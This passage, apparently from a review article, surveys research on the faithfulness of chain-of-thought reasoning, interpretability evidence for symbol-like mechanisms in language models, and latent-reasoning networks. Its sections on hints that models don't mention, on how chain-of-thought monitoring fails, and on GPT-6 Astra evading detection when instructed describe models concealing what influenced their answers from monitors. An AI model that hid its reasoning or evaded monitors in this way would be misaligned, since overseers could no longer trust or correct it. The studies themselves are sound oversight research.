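These proofs show what a network could do with written steps, not what a trained model does with them. The text "5, 3, 9" can be related to the answer in several ways. The small network above depends on the text, so if the 5 were changed to a 4, it would write 5, then 3, and give 3 as its answer. A larger network might do all three steps in one pass and have the answer before it writes anything. Its text would still be correct, but changing the 5 would not affect its answer. Text can also omit something that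 affected the answer. If the question adds that a professor thinks the answer is 3, a model might write "5, 3" and stop one step early without mentioning the professor.

### Cutting the chain short and inserting errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran some of the earliest tests of this kind, on a model with 175 billion parameters (stored values) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of reasoning averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

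In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model had followed the altered reasoning rather than the question.

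The table shows how much the answers depended on the chain for four of the eight sets. A score of 0 means that the shortened or altered chain always led to the original answer, and higher scores mean greater dependence.

| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Civil service logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
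| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

(The science questions come from a quiz that is also called ARC but has nothing to do with Chollet's puzzles.)

The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the science questions, which the model could mostly answer without it. On the logic questions, the model's answer often depended on the written reasoning, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point. A model can therefore depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves its accuracy.

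Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain might help other than through its visible content. Extra tokens give a model more passes through its layers, which it might use for calculations it never writes down. To test this, they replaced the chain with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't improve. The model might also hide information in its choice of words, so they had another model reword the chains, and accuracy stayed about the same.

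Larger models seemed to depend less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after writing a chain than the one with 175 billion did. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) concludes, however, that larger models follow their written steps more, so the 2023 result may not hold for newer models.

A model may give the same answer after an error is inserted into its text even if it used that text. In the squaring example, changing the 5 to a 6 still leads to 9, because 6² = 36 also leaves a remainder of 3. A model might also notice the error and correct it. The test is most informative when the experimenter can calculate in advance which wrong answer the error should produce.

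Researchers can also look for an early answer in a model's internal states. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares when a model's answer first appears there with when the text states it. Finding the answer early with this or any other probe doesn't prove that the model's answer is already fixed.

### Which sentences change the answer

Reasoning models write much longer chains, so checking every sentence may be impractical. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that most influence the answer. They collected one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten difficult maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

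For each sentence $S$, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they kept only the continuations in which the replacement sentence $T$ had a different meaning. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\ \big\|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr].$$

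$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. The sentence's importance is then about 0.55 bits.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each of the five base-16 digits takes up to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first led towards 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal (419,430) and then to binary. This sentence made the model much more likely to reach 19. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would not have revealed its importance, because the model hadn't yet done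 the conversion.

The difference between the two methods held more generally. When Bogdan and colleagues forced early answers, sentences that carried out calculations had the most effect. When they let the model continue, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more, because a calculation often follows almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan. The researchers call these influential sentences "thought anchors".

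They also tested whether later steps used earlier ones, by blocking the model's access to a sentence and measuring how its predictions for later sentences changed. In the base-16 problem, blocking the sentence that gave 419,430 changed the model's predictions for the later sentences that rechecked this number. This is good evidence of stepwise reasoning, since a later step used an earlier result. However, across the 20 chains, this method's scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the first method's. Blocking a sentence also puts the model in an unnatural situation.

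The model sometimes got each of these problems wrong, which makes it easier to find sentences that change the outcome. On a problem it always solves, hardly any single sentence would matter by this measure, even if the model needed the chain as a whole.

### Hints that models don't mention

None of these tests can detect an influence that never appears in the text. To look for such influences, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it when it changes its answer. An early version of this test appears in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy with a chain of thought fell by 21.3 percentage points, although the chains didn't mention the suggestion. When the model answered smaller questions separately, accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

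The best-known test of reasoning models is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or code that appeared to grade the response. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complete.

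Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their changed answers. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains, compared with 28.6% of the final answers that followed them.

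These percentages are less precise than they look. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model can also change its answer by chance, which can look like the effect of a hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, those 16 cases might have looked like unacknowledged use of the hints.

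Researchers also disagree about whether failing to mention a hint makes a chain unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can leave out the hint and still reflect the reasoning that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used naturally worded questions without artificial hints, and still found models justifying biased answers without disclosing the bias and solving problems through plainly illogical steps. Reasoning models did this less than other models.

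### Do hard problems force the steps into the open?

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" in a single pass, without writing about it. METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that such cases reveal little about reasoning that a model can do only by writing it out.

To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, so lucky guesses were unlikely. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly, but others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing any steps. Without writing any steps, all the models could reliably solve the three types of clue taken from Anthropic's earlier tests.

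Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could use only by writing out their reasoning, METR found three in which the model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps for working it out. That low count depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose a clue reads "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7 to get 23. METR's definition counts this reasoning as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the written reasoning was unreliable even for complex clues.

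METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each chain and judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and 96.2% of those where it had not. That may not be accurate enough to detect rare behaviour reliably. If models used a clue in one chain out of 100, about four out of five chains o3 flagged would be false positives. METR also instructed the models to use the clues, because they usually ignored many of them otherwise, and these instructions may have made the models mention the clues more often.

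Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show a case where METR's argument fails. Written reasoning can be necessary for one part of a problem while something else influences the answer without appearing in the text. In their example, a model diagnosing a patient may have to write out steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass.

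They measured such influences by comparing how often a model gave the right diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. If these rates are $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$, the share of right answers that the fact influenced is at least

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}.$$

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it isn't. Then sex influenced at least 20% of its right answers, and that influence should appear in complete chains at least that often. To make sure the chain was necessary, the researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one.

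On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these right answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. The method can't identify which individual answers were affected, and it assumes that a fact with a large enough effect on accuracy is important enough to mention. The four models came from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the result may not apply to the largest models. Even so, the result rules out the explanation that the models reached their answers before writing the chains.

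The two studies are compatible. In METR's harder cases, the model had to reason in writing to use the clue, whereas the patient's sex could affect the diagnosis without any written reasoning. METR expected such exceptions and gave the example of a model that takes a protected characteristic, such as sex, into account when reviewing a CV. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will reliably appear in a chain of thought only if the model has to spend many consecutive tokens working on it. They note that earlier experiments by Scott Emmons and colleagues probably met this condition and found almost no omissions.

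The range of problems that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 got half the questions right on tasks that take a person about three minutes. This task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. The researchers consider three minutes a lower bound, partly because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately. That also affects Bürger and colleagues' test, which may count some chains of reasoning as necessary when the model could have answered without them.

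### What OpenAI reported about its newest model

Companies use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour, so they often measure monitorability. This is how accurately an observer can predict a given property of a model's behaviour, in this case by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can be useful for this even if it leaves out some of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model's detailed safety report, as quoted by The Stack, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial".

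OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and showed no sign of hiding reasoning in unrelated text. But better behaviour doesn't make up for lower monitorability, because monitors are meant to catch the misbehaviour that remains. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check models besides reading their chains of thought. These findings make it risky to assume that METR's reassuring results from 2025 apply to newer models.

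Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped" design, and several safety experts fear that other companies will develop the technique further, until models reason in steps that people can't read at all.

### Applying the tests to visual puzzles

These experiments used exam questions, mathematics and medical cases rather than matrix puzzles or ARC grids. The most similar material was a set of 445 logic puzzles with added hints, which Cornish and Rogers gave to DeepSeek-R1, according to Young. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

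Researchers who study visual puzzles read models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues, for example, used it to decide whether a model had misread a picture or reasoned badly about it. This is reasonable only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answers, and results from other kinds of problems don't guarantee that it does.

The same tests would be easy to adapt. In the matrix puzzle solved by hand, an experimenter could change the sum in a model's written reasoning from four to three and see whether its answer changes to three black squares.

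Even if the model switches, it might still be using the most common attributes among the candidate answers without mentioning them. To measure this, the experimenter could run the same grids with biased and balanced answer sets and apply Bürger and colleagues' formula. If accuracy fell from 90% with biased sets to 60% with balanced ones, the bias would have influenced at least a third of the right answers on the biased sets, provided the balanced sets were no harder in other ways. If the chains mentioned the bias in less than a third of those answers, they would be incomplete, even if every step they contained was correct and necessary.

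## Do language models contain mechanisms that work like rules?

A model's written reasoning can be correct and still omit a factor that determined the answer, so researchers also look in the model's internal states for rules and for anything like the variables in a program. The instruction "repeat the first item" works for any item because "the first item" is a variable that can stand for a word, a colour or a shape. A network that has learned only which particular words tend to go together has no such variable.

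In 1988, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought depends on processing symbols. Gary Marcus and others have since argued that neural networks would need built-in machinery for processing symbols to reason abstractly as people do.

### What an attention head does

Much of the recent evidence concerns attention heads, which copy information between positions in a text. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the token's internal state, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_i$ of the current token with the key $k_j$ of each token up to that point, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

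$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

(This leaves out a constant that scales the scores.) The key determines whether the head takes information from a token, and the value determines which information it takes. A head could therefore select a token because it matches the current word, but copy only that token's position.

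### Three stages in Llama3-70B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose that heads of this sort help Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta, to continue simple patterns. They gave the model prompts made of random words, with two complete examples and one incomplete one:

- cup, sky, cup
- rain, dog, rain
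- pen, lake, ?

Both examples follow the rule ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "pen". Under the study's other rule, ABB, the third word repeats the second, so the answer would be "lake". Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time, while picking one of the last two words at random would be right half the time.

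Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads, which work one after another.

| Heads | Where they work | What they do | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early layers, at the third word of each example | Match the word with its earlier copy and pass on the copy's position | "cup" and "rain" both count as A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | Collect the variables from the third place in each example | The next item should be A |
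| Retrieval heads | Later layers, at the end of the prompt | Find the word that plays A in the last example and copy it | "pen" |

At the second "cup", the query matches the key of the first "cup". The retrieved value mostly encodes position, roughly "first in its example", which makes this "cup" an A. If the example had been "sky, cup, cup", the last "cup" would have matched the one in second position and counted as a B.

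The middle stage resembles the induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in language models. An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. That doesn't work here because neither "pen" nor "lake" has appeared before. The symbolic version continues the sequence of variables instead. The last stage then looks up the variable's value, as a program would.

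### The evidence for the three stages

Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads carry variables by patching states between pairs of prompts like these (one complete example is shown for each).

| Rule | Complete example | Incomplete example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup, sky, cup | pen, lake | pen |
| ABB | sky, cup, cup | lake, pen | pen |

Both complete examples end in "cup", and both prompts have the answer "pen", but the last "cup" is an A in the ABA prompt and a B in the ABB prompt. An experimenter can take a head's output from the ABB prompt and insert it into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word "cup" or the answer "pen", the model's answer should not change. If it carries the variable, the model should now treat the pattern as ABB and answer "lake". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so the patch could not have produced it by copying an answer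 across.

The researchers measured how far each patch moved the model's score for "lake" relative to its score for "pen". If "pen" is ahead by 4 before the patch and "lake" is ahead by 2 after it, the effect is 6. The effects appeared in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. A second test kept the rule the same but swapped "pen" and "lake" in the incomplete example, to find heads that carry the actual word. Those effects appeared in later layers, again at the end of the prompt. In each case, a fairly small number of heads produced the effects.

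Ablation supported the same account. When the researchers removed heads in order of effect, largest first, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, the probability fell that far only after almost all of them were gone. This control has the same weakness as the random features described earlier, because the heads it removes may hardly be active on these prompts. The patching and ablation tests also used only 20 prompts each. The attention patterns, which also matched the account, were averaged over 1,378 prompts for each rule.

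The variables are not perfectly abstract. The first two groups of heads produced similar outputs whenever the variable was the same, but those outputs also contained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. They describe the model as approximately carrying out the three stages.

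The symbolic induction heads' scores hardly correlated with those of ordinary induction heads (0.13), but correlated strongly (0.82) with those of heads that produce "function vectors", which earlier researchers had identified as summaries of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The middle stage may therefore be largely a known mechanism with a new explanation.

### Training small networks on the same rules

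Llama3-70B was trained on so much text that it is hard to say what caused these heads to develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller networks from scratch to control the training data. (Taylor Webb also worked on the Llama study.) Most of the networks had the same design as GPT-2 small. They had to predict the next word in prompts containing one complete example and one incomplete one, such as "cup sky cup pen lake".

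With varied enough training data, these networks also developed symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb found three in one early layer, with the same attention patterns as in Llama3-70B, but they found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, their networks applied the rule by what looks like a rotation of the internal state at the last position.

For example, suppose a network's state has two numbers, $x$ for "pen" and $y$ for "lake", and the output layer reads only the second. Under ABB, the state stays the same and the network outputs "lake". Under ABA, the network rotates the state by 90 degrees, changing $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$. The second number is now $x$, so the network outputs "pen".

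Probes gave results that fit this account. Li and Webb trained a probe on ABA prompts to tell which of two fixed words was the right answer, then tested it on ABB prompts, and also did the reverse. The word playing A is the answer under ABA but not under ABB, so testing on the other rule shows whether a probe follows the word's role or the answer. In the first five of the twelve layers, the probes followed the role 100% of the time. In the last five, they followed the answer 100% of the time, with the change occurring in the two layers between. This shows where roles turn into answers, but Li and Webb report no intervention on the rotation, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the heads.

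### The flip rate

To measure whether a network uses a representation of roles, Li and Webb swapped one role for the other. The third word of the example is the one that reveals the rule, so they averaged the network's internal state at that word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each word and leaves a vector for each role, $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the state $z$ at the third word, in every layer at once:

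$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B.$$

The swap leaves the words in the prompt unchanged. If the network answers "pen" to "cup sky cup pen lake" before the swap, only a change to "lake" counts as a flip. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network, after the swap, gives the answer that the other rule requires.

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways.

| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
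|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of words tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 100 words | 5% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The researchers chose the training data and kept the network the same, so these results are good evidence that varied data causes networks to develop a shared representation of roles. Comparing existing language models couldn't show this, because they differ in many ways at once.

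### How accuracy hides the solution

The result for 200 examples is the least surprising, because those networks memorised their training prompts and failed on new ones. An ordinary test would have shown this failure.

The experiment with tied words is more revealing. Suppose that "cup" and "pen" only play A during training, while "sky" and "lake" only play B. A network could then learn to repeat the first word of the incomplete example if the third word is an A-word, and the second word if it is a B-word, without needing to check whether two words are the same. Li and Webb's networks scored close to 100% on new prompts of this kind, no matter how many words the researchers had tied to a role.

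Reversing the words' roles shows which of the two solutions a network uses. In "sky cup sky lake pen", the rule is still ABA and the answer is "lake". A network that relies on word roles takes "sky" as a sign of ABB and answers "pen". With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained entirely on tied words failed this test. With 10,000 words, networks handled it perfectly, even when trained entirely on tied words. Perhaps learning to compare two words is easier than learning the roles of 10,000.

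The reversed test works like the generalisation regimes for matrix puzzles, and its results agree with those of the intervention. But the two are not fully independent because, according to the paper's appendix, Li and Webb measured this experiment's flip rates on prompts with reversed roles. The near-perfect accuracy comes from prompts with the usual roles.

The networks with 100 words and two rules avoid that problem. Their words had no fixed roles and they answered new prompts correctly, but their flip rate was only 5%. Li and Webb say these networks used a statistical solution but don't describe it. A network with so few words may learn a separate check for each one ("is *cup* in both places?") rather than one check that works for any word. A low flip rate could also mean that the network represents the rule somewhere else or in another form. Training on ten rules instead of two raised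 the flip rate to 95%.

Some networks changed their solution long after they had stopped improving. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the flip rate was low when accuracy first reached 95%, but rose sharply with much more training. Accuracy was already high, so it would not have shown the change. A similar delay occurred in the shortest-path network described earlier.

Network size also affected the flip rate. With 50 words, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and needed about six and a half times as much training before the rate rose. A tiny version with two layers already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. Li and Webb attribute this to the tiny network being too small for the statistical solution, so that it had to learn the general one.

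Because of these late changes, a flip rate depends on when it was measured. In the appendix's plot of the experiment with tied words, networks without tied words had a flip rate of 98% at a vocabulary of 100. The vocabulary experiment found 5% in what seems to be the same condition. The amount of training may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

### Networks without attention heads

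Transformers have features that seem suited to working with variables. An attention head compares tokens directly, and it can find a token by one property and copy another of its properties. Li and Webb removed such features one at a time in experiments with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate stored values for each position | 100% |
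| Same list used as query, key and value | 100% |
| Small network in place of the comparison between query and key | About 90% |
| Multilayer perceptron (no attention) | 100% |

A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network made of a stack of layers that receives the whole prompt at once. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer but reached the same flip rate in all five runs. Like the transformer, it failed the reversed test when the vocabulary was small and there were many tied words.

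Li and Webb found a similar pattern on a task that links names to attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall". A network can solve this by giving each pair its own label, so that "Bob" and "tall" share one. When they swapped the labels, the answer switched to the other attribute 100% of the time in networks, including multilayer perceptrons, that were trained on varied data. It switched only 44% of the time when every word in training was always a name or always an attribute.

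For this task at least, the training data mattered more than the network's design. Nobody yet knows how a multilayer perceptron carries out the rule. The flip rate shows that a signal for the rule exists and affects the answer, but not the steps by which the network applies the rule.

### Tracing a two-step question in Claude

The ABA rule takes only one step to apply once the network has found it. Researchers have mostly studied longer chains inside large models using questions that combine two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out "Texas" first, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

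They used circuit tracing, a method Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second set of components to imitate the model's ordinary layers (those outside the attention heads), using 30 million features that people can label. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the points are active features and the arrows show how strongly one feature affects another. Extra points stand for whatever the replacement components fail to reproduce. They then removed the weak arrows and grouped related features by hand.

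In the graph for this prompt, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside this two-step route.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second step evidently used whichever state the first step supplied, as stepwise reasoning requires.

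The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. It also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In Llama3-70B, the comparison that turned "cup" into an A took place in its attention patterns, so this kind of graph could show that information had moved between two words but not why it had moved.

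Other models may not split such questions into steps so neatly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether language models answer a two-step question, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, by finding the state first or by storing the relation between a city and its state's capital as one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model found the intermediate answer, such as Texas, but its later layers often did not use it.

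### Words that a model could say but doesn't

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for words that an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, the method measures how a small change to that state would affect the final layer at this token and every later one, then averages over 1,000 varied prompts:

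$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a readable summary of the state. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens because a table of effects like $J_\ell$ is known in mathematics as a Jacobian.

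For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

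The direction for "spider" might also have contained some of the answer, "8", in which case the swap would not show that the model reasons in steps. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the linking item with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the linking item took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

The lens can also show the order of several steps. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 49, without writing anything first. The lens showed 21 as the top word about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42, and finally 49. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the result.

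The closest thing to a variable in this study appears in prompts that ask different questions about one item. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way in each prompt changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to match, so different questions could use the same new value. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

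The study also shows that a model may not use a fact that can be read from its internal states. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

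The lens reveals only some of what a model does. The directions it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the internal states, and processing that has become routine may not use them. It can name only concepts that are a single token, and people can't make sense of some of its readings. For research on rules, its most important limit is that it lists words without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought "a spider has eight legs" or from a quite different one. Outsiders can try the method, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

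### Does this settle the dispute over symbols?

Yang and colleagues say their results "point toward a resolution" of the debate between symbolic and neural accounts of reasoning. They think each side was partly right, because networks come to reason abstractly by developing some symbol-processing machinery of their own, without needing it built in.

A multilayer perceptron has no part designed for variables, but it still learned a signal for the rule, and that signal works with new words. This is strong evidence that networks don't need built-in machinery for this kind of task.

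The claim that abstract reasoning in networks generally depends on symbols has much less support. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the most convincing evidence for a new ability is a compact internal mechanism that causes the behaviour. They count Yang and colleagues' study as such evidence, but say that only a handful of abilities have evidence of this kind and that most of the 137 listed in an earlier survey remain untested.

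It is also debatable whether these networks have variables. With only two rules, "the third word has role A" and "this is the ABA rule" are always true together. Swapping A for B could therefore just switch the network from one rule to the other. A switch between rules that works for any words is still abstract, but a variable should also work in other patterns. The networks trained on ten rules don't resolve this, because the swap there was only between ABABA and ABABB. A better test would take the vector for A from three-word examples and insert it at the end of a longer pattern such as ABCB. If the vector stands for a variable, the network should then repeat the first word instead of the second.

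Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is simple compared with matrix puzzles. It involves one relation, sameness, between words that the prompt has already separated. The matrix solved by hand earlier needs three different rules, and the solver has to discover which attributes matter. The questions about Dallas and spiders have more steps, but each step recalls a fact the model already knew, and the model did not have to infer a new rule. None of these studies examined a model's internal states while it solved a matrix or an ARC puzzle, which would require it to infer new rules and reason through several steps.

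## Do networks that reason without words work step by step?

In latent reasoning, a network runs its layers again on the internal states they have just produced, instead of writing down a result and reading it again. In the earlier squaring example, a network with enough layers for one step could produce a state that stands for 5, run on that state to get 3, and run once more to get 9. This leaves no text, so anyone checking the steps has to look for them in the changing states.

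### Two states that change at different speeds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced the best-studied example, a network with 27 million parameters called HRM. It takes in a whole grid, such as an unfinished Sudoku, and outputs a whole grid. In between, it keeps a fast state, $z_L$, and a slow state, $z_H$, each with 512 numbers for every cell. Two four-layer transformers update them:

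$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H,\ x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L),$$

where $x$ is the input grid as a list of numbers. In the standard settings, HRM updates the fast state twice and the slow state once, then repeats this cycle and reads an answer from the slow state. That completes one pass, and the next pass starts from the states the last one produced. After 16 passes, the numbers have gone through 384 layers, although the network has only eight. Wang, Li and colleagues took the two speeds from the brain, and wanted the slow part to plan while the fast part handled detailed calculations.

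After every pass, a small extra output estimates whether stopping or continuing is more likely to lead to the right answer. This lets HRM stop working on most Sudokus after fewer than two passes during training. In tests, researchers usually let it run all 16 passes.

HRM also learns after every pass, when the training procedure compares the current answer with the correct one and adjusts the stored values. The next pass takes the resulting states as if they were part of the input, so training never adjusts a pass for its effect on later ones. Each pass therefore learns to produce the final answer itself, and nothing in the training directly rewards a partial result that the next pass could use.

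For ARC, the training data include the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. HRM receives one input grid at a time, with a learned list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. During the test, it solves 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each grid and submits the two most common answers.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. It includes an ordinary transformer that answers in one pass, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM that Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*.

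| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudokus | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass transformer | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.3 |

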